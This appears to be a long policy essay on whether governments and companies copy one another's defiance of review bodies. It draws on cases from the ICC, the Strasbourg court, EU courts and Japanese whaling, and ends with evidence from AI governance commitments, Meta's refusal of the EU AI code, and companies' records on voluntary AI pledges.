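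In October 2025, Putin also visited Tajikistan, another member. In January 2025, Italian police arrested a less prominent suspect, Osama Elmasry Njeem, whom the court wanted for crimes in Libya, but the government flew him home. The judges referred Italy to the Assembly on 26 January 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The Assembly has limited powers to punish members.

These refusals are less alike than they appear. Mongolia depends on Russia for most of its fuel, Hungary's government was a close political ally of Netanyahu, and Italy relies on Libyan armed groups to hold back migrants. None of them was following the African Union, and they shared no grievance. All three valued their relationship with the suspect's country, and the court could not punish them for protecting that relationship.

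The ICC still obtains arrests. The Philippines handed over its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, six years after it left the court. By then, his family had fallen out with the government. In December 2025, Germany surrendered Khaled El Hishri, a Libyan suspect in the same investigation as Njeem. The ICC was equally weak in all these cases, so its weakness explains why a government with a reason to refuse could do so with few consequences, but not why Germany complied and Italy did not.

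### Opportunity, grievance or request

The three regimes differ in when the review body became weak. At the WTO, the weakness came before most of the other members' refusals and made them possible. In southern Africa, it came afterwards, when the other governments responded to Zimbabwe's defeat. The ICC was weak from the start, though years of unanswered findings made this more obvious. Therefore, only the WTO provides strong evidence that one member's attack on a review body caused later defiance by members that did not share its aims. Even there, the United States did far more than reject a finding. Before 2017, it had rejected many WTO rulings in practice, sometimes for years, and the system had kept working.

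Requests mattered most in Africa, where the African Union and SADC gave governments a forum where they could act together. Shared grievance is harder to separate from self-interest. A president who objects to courts that try presidents may be defending a principle, afraid of being tried himself, or both.

More countries joining the MPIA would make a good test, because joining stops governments from appealing into the void in disputes with fellow members but not with outsiders. Suppose a group of governments accepted 30% of the rulings against them before joining. If they later accept 80% of those won by fellow members but still only 30% of those won by outsiders, the missing appeals body probably allowed them to refuse. If they accept 80% from both, their attitude to the rules has changed. The cases so far look more like the first pattern, but there are too few to rely on, and researchers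 would need to compare disputes of similar value between governments on similar terms.

For the ICC, the most useful missing evidence is a list of the invitations that wanted leaders never received or quietly declined. If al-Bashir visited members more often after each finding the Council failed to act on, but did not visit non-members more often, the Council's inaction probably encouraged his hosts. In southern Africa, the records of ministers' meetings between 2009 and 2012 could show whether other governments had already raised their own fears of being sued when Zimbabwe asked for their support.

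## Whether evasion can be told from principled objection

Nearly every government that rejects a finding gives a legal or moral reason. A principled objection is sincere, while a pretext sounds much the same but hides another motive, such as saving money or protecting an ally. The distinction matters to how non-compliance spreads because a government can borrow an argument without sharing the motives of whoever made it first. Over the past two decades, judges or ministers in Britain, Germany, Russia and Poland have argued, for very different ends, that a national constitution or parliament can sometimes override a European court.

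### Votes for British prisoners

British law stops convicted prisoners from voting while they are in custody, a ban that dates from 1870. John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged it, and on 6 October 2005 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for him by 12 votes to 5. The majority objected that the ban applied automatically, whether a prisoner was serving one day or life, and that Parliament had never weighed it against modern human rights standards. The five dissenters, who included the court's president and his successor, thought the court was taking on the work of a legislature. *Analysing the Prisoner Voting Saga and the British Challenge to Strasbourg* (Bates, 2014) also describes the judgment as ambiguous about what sort of law would be acceptable.

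British ministers at first accepted that they had to comply. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hora v. the United Kingdom* (2025) quotes their statement to Parliament in December 2010 that reform was "not a choice: it is a legal obligation". They planned to let prisoners serving less than four years vote unless the sentencing judge decided otherwise. But on 10 February 2011, MPs voted 234 to 22 for a non-binding motion to keep the ban. In October 2012, Prime Minister David Cameron promised that prisoners would not get the vote under his government. A committee of both houses recommended a compromise in 2013 that would let prisoners serving 12 months or less vote, but the government never introduced a bill.

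The UK Supreme Court had resisted Strasbourg over hearsay evidence in *Horncastle*, but in *Chester* (2013) it followed *Hirst*, although the Attorney General had asked it not to. Lord Sumption found Strasbourg's position "very curious" because it let a state take the vote from everyone sentenced to more than a certain term but not from everyone sentenced to prison, and never explained why. But he agreed with Lord Mance that calling the ban a fundamental feature of British law would be a great exaggeration, and he saw no realistic prospect that more argument would persuade Strasbourg.

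The Committee of Ministers, where member governments supervise how states carry out the court's judgments, kept pressing Britain. Adams (2019), in *Prisoners' Voting Rights*, credits the committee's dialogue with the British government for the settlement that followed. In November 2017, twelve years after *Hirst*, the justice secretary, David Lidington, announced that prisoners on temporary release could vote and that courts would tell offenders at sentencing that they were losing the vote. The government told the committee that administrative measures were the best way to deal with the cases "credibly, effectively and swiftly".

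*Prisoner voting in the UK and Scotland* (SPICe Spotlight, 2018) called the changes "very minimal in scope". Lidington expected them to affect up to 100 offenders at a time. By the government's later figures, the prison population was about 90,000. Some 16,000 of these prisoners could vote, mostly because they were awaiting trial, and 10,000 were foreigners who were ineligible anyway, which left about 64,000 under the ban. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers nevertheless closed the cases in December 2018, citing states' wide discretion over voting rules (*Execution of the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights*, 2018).

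In September 2025, the Strasbourg court unanimously found no violation in the case of Michael Hora, a repeat rapist who had been unable to vote in the 2019 election. It examined only whether the ban was fair to him, not the law as a whole, so someone serving a few weeks for shoplifting might still have a stronger case. But Britain had kept its ban for general elections almost intact, and the court had never awarded the prisoners damages. Another government could conclude that it can keep a disputed law by waiting and making a small concession.

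### Warnings that others would follow

Nicolas Bratza, a former president of the Strasbourg court, warned that Britain's attitude could lead to complaints of double standards and "a wider refusal to implement ECtHR judgments across the Council of Europe". Nils Muižnieks, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, thought some states would probably follow Britain and that this could be the beginning of the end for the system. Leach and Donald (2013) report both warnings in *Hostility to the European Court and the risks of contagion*.

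Leach and Donald thought non-compliance might already be spreading to Ukraine. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights ordered Ukraine to reinstate Oleksandr Volkov, a Supreme Court judge whom parliament had dismissed in a vote where some members cast absent colleagues' ballots. Ukraine did not do so. Aleksandr Lavrinovich, who chaired the council that appoints and dismisses judges, called for "realistic" judgments and said that Britain would very much like to leave the European Convention on Human Rights.

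The remark is weak evidence that Britain's example influenced Ukraine. Lavrinovich's main argument was that no country could restore people to their old positions, which had nothing to do with Britain. Ukraine also had 910 judgments awaiting implementation, so it had little need of a foreign example to ignore another. Leach had a stake in the case, since he directed the centre that represented Volkov. Ukraine reinstated Volkov in early 2015, after a change of government, while Britain was still refusing to carry out *Hirst*.

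Ireland and Cyprus, by contrast, both passed laws in 2006 that let prisoners vote, although *Hirst* did not formally bind them. Their example shows that the same judgment could spread compliance, but not how governments would respond to an open refusal, because both countries acted before Britain's resistance had hardened.

### Russia's foreign precedents

Russia's 1993 constitution explicitly denies the vote to people whom a court has sentenced to confinement. In July 2013, in *Anchugov and Gladkov*, the Strasbourg court found that this ban violated the convention too. A group of Russian members of parliament then asked the country's Constitutional Court whether Russia had to carry out judgments that conflicted with the constitution.

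On 14 July 2015, Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the country could refuse to carry out a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights if it had no other way to avoid violating the constitution. Officials who suspected a conflict had to ask the Constitutional Court to decide. Parliament wrote the procedure into law that December. According to Partlett and Khramova in *Interpretation and the Impossibility of Implementation in Russian Prisoner Voting*, the Constitutional Court presented its position as normal for Europe and cited foreign judgments for the first time in more than 20 years.

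The precedents fit the Russian ruling less well than the court implied.

| Court that Russia cited | What that court had decided | What happened to the Strasbourg judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, *Görgülü* | German courts must take Strasbourg judgments into account, but the constitution ranks higher | The German court upheld the father's rights against a defiant lower court |
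| Italy's Constitutional Court, on pensions earned in Switzerland | Italian judges must weigh a pensioner's rights against other constitutional values | Italy kept its pension rule |
| Austria's Constitutional Court, 1987 | Basic constitutional principles might limit how far Austria could follow Strasbourg | Parliament later amended the constitution |
| UK Supreme Court, *Chester* | British judges should follow *Hirst* | Ministers resisted until 2017 |

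The British citation is the oddest because the Russian judges, who could have cited Cameron as an example of resistance, instead cited a court that had refused to join him.

The legal scholar Lauri Mälksoo (2016) nevertheless takes the comparison seriously in *Russia's Constitutional Court Defies the European Court of Human Rights*. He accepts that Russia's court should have the same rights as Germany's, and finds that the foreign judgments share its idea that the national constitution is the highest law. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had tried to distinguish *Görgülü* by arguing that the German judges were balancing the rights of private individuals, while Russia wanted to balance an individual's rights against the state's interests. Mälksoo points out that the Italian pension case also set an individual against the state.

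But Mälksoo also thinks the Russian court went much further than the others, because it created a procedure for refusing to carry out judgments. The claim that national judges can protect rights better than Strasbourg is more convincing in a country whose judges are independent, and foreign scholars had observed that Russia's Constitutional Court was becoming more subservient to the government.

Mälksoo considers it plausible that British resistance encouraged the Russian court. The British and German examples also made the Russian judges' position look more respectable. But the timing suggests that British resistance was not the main cause. The court's chairman, Valery Zorkin, wrote in October 2010, several months before the House of Commons vote, that his patience with Strasbourg would soon run out. Strasbourg had just contradicted his court in *Markin*, a case about the unequal treatment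 of mothers and fathers in the army. Calls in the Russian parliament to give the constitution priority led to nothing at the time. The Russian court acted only after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and its relations with the West collapsed.

### From prisoners' votes to the Yukos award

The justice ministry's first request under the new law concerned prisoners' right to vote. On 19 April 2016, the Constitutional Court ruled that Russia could not carry out *Anchugov and Gladkov* because the wording of the constitution left no room for compromise. As a partial remedy, the court said parliament could stop classifying "settlement colonies", the least prison-like places of confinement, as places where inmates lose the vote.

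Two judges dissented. Sergei Kazantsev read the constitution as setting an upper limit on how far parliament could restrict prisoners' votes, so parliament was free to restrict them less, and he thought it was obliged to. Vladimir Yaroslavtsev thought parliament could define imprisonment more narrowly in ordinary law, and cited *Görgülü* in favour of using the convention as a guide to the constitution. He wanted to follow Strasbourg, but relied on the same German precedent that the Russian court used to support its claim to override Strasbourg.

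Russia's constitution was in real conflict with the convention. Russia adopted its ban five years before it ratified the convention in 1998, and twelve years before *Hirst*. The dispute also ended much as Britain's did. The Committee of Ministers closed the case in September 2019, after Russia introduced a sentence of community work in special centres, whose residents can vote.

The next case concerned Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up over unpaid taxes. In July 2014, the Strasbourg court ordered Russia to pay Yukos's former shareholders €1,866,104,634. According to HSE's *Judgment of the Constitutional Court of the Russian Federation*, the award covered unlawful tax penalties for 2000 and 2001 and excessive enforcement fees. On 19 January 2017, Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the country could not pay the award. This was the first time the highest court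 of a Council of Europe state had rejected a compensation order, according to legal scholar Maxim Timofeev's *Money Makes the Court Go Round* (Verfassungsblog, 2017).

The court had three main reasons. It had already approved the tax and enforcement laws that officials had used against Yukos. The state had needed revenue after the economic uncertainty of the late 1990s. And Yukos had avoided taxes in bad faith, so paying its shareholders from the budget would offend equality and justice.

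None of this conflicts with the text of the constitution. In *To Pay or Not to Pay*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, the legal scholar Tatiana Khramova notes that no provision forbids such payments and that one guarantees the right to appeal to international bodies. In December 2013, the court itself had held that Russia must by all means carry out final judgments that award compensation. Khramova also finds a logical error in the argument about tax law. A law can be compatible with a constitution without being required by it, just as a constitution that allows a speed limit of 50 does not thereby forbid one of 60.

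Observers linked the new doctrine to Yukos from the start. On the day of the 2015 ruling, The Moscow Times (2015) quoted Alexei Kravtsov, chairman of the Moscow Court of Arbitration, as saying he thought it reflected a public unwillingness to carry out Strasbourg's decisions, including the one on Yukos. Partlett and Khramova think the ministry probably chose prisoners' votes as its first case because the conflict with the constitution was so clear. If so, the ministry used a defensible refusal to prepare the way for a much less defensible one. No published record proves that it had this plan, and Zorkin's hostility to Strasbourg was older than the Yukos award. But the court used the same procedure for both cases within nine months.

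In 2020, Russia added to its constitution the ban on enforcing international decisions that contradict it. *Amendments to the 1993 Constitution of the Russian Federation Concerning International Law* treats this as codifying what the Constitutional Court had already decided. The Yukos award was still unpaid when the Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

### Germany's bonds and Poland's judges

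A similar argument about the limits of a foreign court's power passed from Germany to Poland. In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow the European Court of Justice on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. It objected that nobody had shown that the programme's benefits were in proportion to its economic side effects. Germany's central bank would have had to stop taking part only if the European Central Bank failed to show this within three months. The German judges had raised their doubts with the European court in 2017, before making their own decision.

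Poland's prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, praised the judgment as one of the most important in the European Union's history. His government was in a dispute with the Union over changes that gave politicians more control over the courts. In March 2021, soon after a European ruling on how Poland appointed its senior judges, Morawiecki asked Poland's Constitutional Tribunal to review the Union's founding treaty. On 7 October, with two judges dissenting, the tribunal held that parts of the treaty conflicted with the Polish constitution insofar as they let European judges examine whether Polish judges were lawfully appointed.

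Daniel Kelemen and the legal scholar Laurent Pech had predicted this kind of use in *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism* (2019). Constitutional pluralism is the theory that national and European courts both have a claim to the last word and should settle their conflicts through dialogue. Kelemen and Pech argue that it gives autocratic governments a respectable excuse once they control their own constitutional court. Their examples include Hungary, where the government wanted to resist European refugee quotas. In late 2016, its referendum drew too few voters to be valid, and it then failed to amend the constitution. Within weeks, the Constitutional Court found that the constitution already protected Hungary's "constitutional identity" against the Union.

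The Polish tribunal's defenders have a better case than the timing suggests. Poland's constitution is by its own terms the supreme law, and it lets the government transfer powers to international bodies only "in relation to certain matters". The EU treaties give the Union no general power to organise national courts. The tribunal had also asserted the constitution's supremacy in 2005, when the tribunal's independence was not in doubt. Polish ministers could fairly point out that politicians help choose judges in Germany too.

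Under the 2005 judgment, however, Poland's options in an irreconcilable conflict were to amend its constitution, seek a change in European law or leave the Union. The government did none of these after the 2021 ruling. In 2022 it abolished a disciplinary chamber for judges that the European court had ordered it to suspend. At the time, the Union was withholding billions of euros in recovery money and fining Poland €1 million a day. If the constitution had required Poland to resist, financial pressure should not have changed the government's position.

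The tribunal's own membership was part of the dispute. In 2015, the new parliamentary majority filled three seats to which the previous parliament had already elected judges. In May 2021, the Strasbourg court held that a panel including one of these replacements was not a lawful tribunal. The European Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about the whole tribunal in December 2025. Poland's tribunal therefore had an interest in the question it was judging, since a European power to examine judicial appointments could extend to its own members.

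The German court had no comparable interest in bond purchases and ruled against the wishes of its own government, so its objection was much less likely to be a pretext. That does not make the judgment right, and its defenders and critics still disagree over whether national judges should assess a central bank's reasoning at all.

### Evasion that keeps to the letter of the law

A government can also defeat the purpose of a rule without rejecting anything. In *Evading International Norms* (2021), the political scientist Zoltán Búzás distinguishes a legal rule from the broader norm behind it and argues that the rule seldom covers everything the norm condemns. Governments exploit the gap when voters at home want them to violate the norm and outsiders press them to obey the law.

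One of Búzás's cases is France's expulsion of Roma migrants. In August 2010, the French interior ministry instructed officials to clear illegal camps, especially Roma camps. The instruction leaked, and on 13 September the ministry corrected it on paper by issuing a replacement that named no ethnic group. The next day, the European commissioner Viviane Reding said she expected legal action against France for discrimination. The Commission later dropped the threat of a discrimination case, and the expulsions continued.

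Japan's whaling in the Antarctic is the best-known dispute of this type. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan lodged a formal objection, which exempted it, but withdrew it after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Its commercial hunt in the Antarctic ended in 1987. The pressure against its open objection led Japan to a less conspicuous way to continue whaling. The same year, it began to hunt in the Antarctic under Article VIII of the whaling convention, which lets any member issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research".

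Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over the second phase of the programme, which began in 2005. This phase roughly doubled the annual target for minke whales, to about 850, and also set targets of 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. By the time of the case, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales, 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. It could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales.

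On 31 March 2014, the court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. The judges reasoned that officials might have several motives, so they assessed whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated scientific aims, not what Japanese officials really wanted. Japan had not seriously studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on non-lethal methods. When catches fell far below the targets, partly because protesters disrupted the hunt, Japan neither changed the targets nor explained how the research could still succeed. In the 2012–13 season it caught 103 whales against a target of 850, a shortfall that should have troubled any scientist who needed the full sample for a valid result.

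The court's method works only where the government has a stated aim that others can measure, so it would be harder to apply to a claim about national identity. But the court doesn't have to determine what officials believe, and it can identify an excuse that was sincere when the government first made it and later became a habit.

Japan said it was deeply disappointed but cancelled the programme. In October 2015, it stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on living resources in the sea. That winter it returned to the Antarctic with a new programme and a target of 333 minke whales. In 2019, it left the whaling commission, stopped its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where it no longer needed a scientific reason.

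Like these cases, Britain's settlement of the prisoner voting dispute met the judgment formally and changed little. But Britain said plainly that the ban would remain, and the Committee of Ministers accepted the deal knowing that. Because the settlement needed the reviewers' consent, it was a compromise rather than evasion in Búzás's sense, which relies on reviewers being unable to object.

### Observable signs of sincerity

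These disputes suggest five tests that outsiders can apply without access to private papers.

A sincere objection often exists before the government knows how burdensome compliance will be. Since 1993, long before the bond purchases, Germany's Constitutional Court has claimed the authority to review whether European institutions exceed their powers. By contrast, the Russian court changed its view of compensation after the Yukos award.

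Sincere objectors also have reason to keep a refusal narrow, because they value the rest of the regime. A member that disagrees with a single judgment does not need to claim a general power to reject judgments, so a broad refusal is suspicious when the stated problem is small.

Goodin's account of would-be law-makers emphasises the test of equal treatment. The objector should accept the same argument from others and keep to its own earlier statements when they become inconvenient. In 2011, for example, when Italy was in Strasbourg defending its restrictions on prisoners' votes, Britain intervened to argue that every member should have more freedom to decide.

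An objector that cares about the rule's purpose can usually suggest another way to serve it. Russia's proposal on settlement colonies would have given some prisoners the vote, and the German court told the central bank how to answer its complaint. The last test is whether the objector accepts further review by someone it does not control, since refusal suggests that it expects to lose.

| Case | Objection older than the cost? | Narrow? | Applied evenly? | Another remedy? | Further review? |
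|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, prisoners' votes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only in 2017 | Yes |
| Germany, bond purchases | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly; it consulted the European judges first |
| Russia, prisoners' votes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, by the Committee of Ministers |
| Russia, Yukos | No | No | No; it contradicted the court's 2013 position | Barely; perhaps from newly found company assets | No |
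| Poland, judicial appointments | Partly | No | In words | No | No |
| Japan, research whaling | No | No; the target doubled | Yes; any member could issue permits | No | Until 2015 |

The tests are clearest on Yukos, where almost everything points to a pretext, and fairly clear on the German case. But Russia's refusal on prisoners' votes does at least as well on the tests as Britain's, even though the Russian government may have chosen the case to establish a power it wanted for other purposes. A government with good lawyers can pick a sympathetic dispute, keep its refusal narrow and suggest a modest remedy. Because the tests examine one refusal at a time, they can miss a strategy that spans several.

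A narrow refusal can also be entirely self-interested. When Italy sent home a Libyan suspect wanted by the International Criminal Court, it needed only an exception for one man, not a theory of sovereignty. Sincere objectors may also fail the timing test by objecting only after a judgment, because few officials think about a rule's implications until a judgment makes them concrete. Hardly anyone in Parliament had discussed prisoners' votes for decades before *Hirst*, but that does not make every later speech insincere.

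Evasion is also hard to tell from principled objection because a state has no single motive. British ministers admitted a legal duty that many members of parliament resented, and the country's highest court sided with Strasbourg. Bates argues that prisoners' votes had become secondary to a wider quarrel about how far Strasbourg should intrude in British affairs. Some politicians were defending parliamentary sovereignty, some disliked the court and some feared headlines about murderers voting. Scholars can therefore disagree about whether a refusal was principled, as they have about Britain's.

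Other members may find the tests more useful for judging a refusal's likely effects than for judging whether it was sincere. A narrow refusal that comes with a remedy gives other governments little to copy, even if it was made cynically, while a broad claim by sincere judges that the constitution always prevails can do much more damage.

### Why a costly procedure could separate the two

Governments can easily fake most of these signs once they know that others are looking for them. Accepting review by an independent panel is harder to fake if losing has serious consequences, because a government with a weak case is more likely to lose.

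Suppose, using invented numbers, that rejecting a finding is worth 5 to a government, whatever its motive. The regime tolerates a rejection only if the government defends it before an independent panel. A government that loses its case suffers a penalty of 10, perhaps through suspended benefits, but keeps the 5. Sincere objectors lose 30% of the time, because they can be honestly mistaken about the law, while governments using a pretext lose 80% of the time.

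A sincere objector with a 30% chance of losing expects 5 − 0.3 × 10 = +2, so it goes ahead. An evader with an 80% chance of losing expects 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −3, so it does better to comply. If ten governments of each type were considering a rejection, only the ten sincere ones would go before the panel, and about three of them would lose. Losing would therefore not be evidence of bad faith, because only sincere governments would have risked the penalty.

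The threshold is a 50% chance of losing, where the expected penalty equals the gain of 5. The procedure separates sincere objectors from evaders only if the objectors' chance of losing is below 50% and the evaders' chance is above it. A biased panel can move either group's chance across the threshold.

| Panel | Sincere objector's chance of losing | Sincere objector's expected result | Evader's chance of losing | Evader's expected result | Who goes ahead |
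|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | +2 | 80% | −3 | Sincere objectors |
| Biased towards the review body | 60% | −1 | 95% | −4.5 | Nobody |
| Biased towards objecting governments | 10% | +4 | 40% | +1 | Both |

A panel that almost always sides with the review body silences honest objectors who might have corrected the review body's mistakes. It also gives governments a fair reason to reject the procedure, so outsiders can no longer treat a refusal to appear as a sign of guilt. If the panel favours objecting governments, evaders can win its approval, which makes their pretexts look respectable. Poland's tribunal shows the danger of letting a government's own appointees decide.

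Bias that depends on power would be worse than either. If the panel were lenient with large states and harsh with small ones, powerful evaders would appear before it and sincere objectors from weak states would stay away. Anyone who took willingness to appear as proof of good faith would then trust the wrong governments.

Even a fair panel can fail to deter evasion if the stakes are too high. Suppose an evader would gain 12 by rejecting a finding, as it might if this let it avoid a very large compensation bill. It would expect 12 − 8 = +4 and would go ahead. Raising the penalty to 20 would deter that evader, who would then expect −4, but it would also deter a sincere objector whose gain was still only 5, who would now expect −1.

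The regime must also be able to enforce the penalty. A government that has already rejected one finding may reject the panel's too. If an evader with 5 to gain expected to escape the penalty of 10 half the time, its expected penalty would fall from 8 to 4, and defending its pretext would bring a net gain of 1.

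## What AI commitments show so far

No international body can yet issue binding findings on advanced AI, so the evidence on how non-compliance spreads is indirect. It comes from governments that declined to sign declarations, companies that declined to sign codes, and developers that let outsiders examine their work.

### Who reviews AI now

The 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise research for governments but have no mandate to judge anyone's conduct. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

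Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of state AI institutes in November 2024. The institutes compare methods for testing AI models, and some test new models when developers give them access. The network cannot order a developer or a government to do anything.

Companies can also report to the OECD on how they follow a voluntary code that the G7 governments launched in 2023. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) counts 31 organisations reporting. Of the 26 that build or use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight said they assess the whole system around a model, including the tools and data it can reach. These are self-reports, and they are a poor guide to companies that never report.

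Some governments want a stronger body. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call to control the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models, and 22 leaders endorsed it. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross agreed levels of capability. The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

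The European Commission comes closest to a review body with binding powers, though it reviews companies rather than states. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). In November, the Commission was still questioning the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission asks such questions before it makes any finding, so no leading developer is yet known to have rejected a finding.

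### Governments that declined to sign

A government that declines to join a regime has not broken a promise, rejected a finding or denied a review body's authority. It may even have stayed out because it takes promises seriously and doubts it could keep this one. Its refusal can still affect other governments, which hear its reasons and may come to expect less cooperation. Refusals to sign can therefore help test whether governments copy one another, but not whether a review body would survive if its members defied it.

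At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government objected instead that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Asked whether Britain was following the United States, the prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons.

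That denial proves little, because Britain was eager for good relations with the new American administration. Its later conduct is better evidence. In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, Britain endorsed a declaration on military AI that the United States and China declined to sign. Only 35 of the more than 80 countries taking part signed, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which draws on a Reuters report. The declaration was not legally binding and covered matters such as keeping humans accountable for AI weapons.

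About 60 governments, including the United States, had endorsed a similar text at the previous military summit, in Seoul in September 2024, so at least 25 of them did not sign in A Coruña. This drop is the best candidate for contagion among states because it coincided with the loss of the most powerful supporter. But Gamereactor offers other explanations for the reluctance. Relations between Washington and its European allies were strained, which could have been a common cause of the refusals, and governments feared falling behind rivals who accepted fewer limits.

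Fear of rivals makes the order of events less informative, because a government that expects its rival to stay out may stay out first, as in the stag hunt. Refusals on the same day can therefore depend on one another. The names of the 25 or more governments that dropped out would help more than the dates. Washington's influence would be the more likely cause if most of them relied on American protection but had no dangerous neighbours, while self-protection would be more likely if most had hostile neighbours.

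The record of four powerful states does not look like a single refusal spreading:

| Text | United States | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Declined | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Signed | Signed |
| Call for control of frontier models, September 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

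Absence from the September list is also weaker evidence than a refusal, because the call remained open for more signatures. In November, France led its own statement, in which governments and companies promised to share information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI. Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all joined, according to Global News. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that such a statement would never work without regulators to follow it up.

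The American refusals have an obvious domestic cause. The previous administration endorsed the 2024 military text, but the new one opposes international AI rules in general. President Trump told the UN on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). European officials seem to see the position as tied to the president. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that they renewed their push for a global pact in November, hoping Trump's midterm losses would make agreement easier.

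Only one other government joined the United States in voting against the members of the scientific panel, even though the United States is the lead state in AI and its opposition should be the easiest to copy. But voting for a panel of experts requires little sacrifice, so a government that resisted American pressure on that vote might still follow the American example on a treaty that limited its own developers.

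### Meta's refusal to sign the EU code

Companies offer a closer look at how competitors respond to an open refusal. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on every provider of general-purpose models in the EU market. To help providers comply, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign can show they obey the law by following the code, while others must prove it by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

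Meta rejected the EU's AI Code of Practice on 18 July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, and cited European businesses with similar concerns. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes his statement, which called the rules an "over-reach" that would hold back European companies too.

Thirteen days later, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would sign only the safety chapter. It described other parts of the rules as harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions as "over-reach", according to *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Shah, 2025). Meta had also used the word "over-reach", but companies often use it about regulation, so it is weak evidence that xAI borrowed Meta's argument. xAI also accepted the chapter written specifically for the most advanced developers, so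 Meta's refusal influenced it only in part, if at all.

Google and OpenAI had already said they would sign the code, and Microsoft's president thought his company probably would. All three signed. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI, and listed xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. Meta was still not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

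In April, the European Commission had listed 28 full signatories. Eight small organisations had since disappeared from the list and one had joined. The Commission gives no reason. The eight may have withdrawn, closed, or turned out not to provide models. Whatever the reason, a developer that watches what Google and OpenAI do is unlikely to change its behaviour because a small consultancy has left.

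Meta's refusal to sign the code probably had little effect on its rivals, because refusing brings little advantage. Suppose obeying the AI Act costs a developer 10 whether it signs or not, and signing saves it 2 in legal work but adds 1 in extra duties. Signing then leaves the developer 1 better off, whatever Meta does. If refusing had exempted Meta from the law, rivals that signed would have faced a cost of 9 that Meta avoided, and they would have been under much more pressure to refuse too.

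Meta also seems to have objected to this code in particular rather than to all outside rules. In July 2026, it announced that it would sign a different European code, on labelling AI-generated content (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). More than 180 organisations had signed that code by August. A narrow refusal is one sign of a principled objection, though a company can easily keep its refusal narrow when the underlying law applies anyway.

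Quiet non-compliance looks more common than open refusal. According to Mondaq, some of the AI Office's requests in August went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. That is more companies than have signed the code. Some may lack the staff to comply, and others may be waiting to see whether anyone gets fined. If the office fines a prominent company and that company refuses to correct the problem, these companies would be a good group to watch, since each would already have its own request from the office to answer.

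### How well companies have kept their promises

Companies that sign voluntary commitments may still do little to meet them. In July 2023, seven developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Other companies joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the signatories on public evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

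Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, because a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. But a simple compliance spiral does not easily explain the large differences between companies, since all 16 could see that many others were doing little, and some still did much more than the rest.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks that set out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. Four more signed later. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025. During 2025, the American evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 had missed the deadline. Although non-compliance was common, the trend was towards more compliance, since only three companies had published a framework before Seoul.

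The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has graded developers' safety practices several times. Its index covers more than the Seoul and White House commitments, and its criteria changed between editions, so small changes in a developer's grade are weak evidence of a change in compliance.

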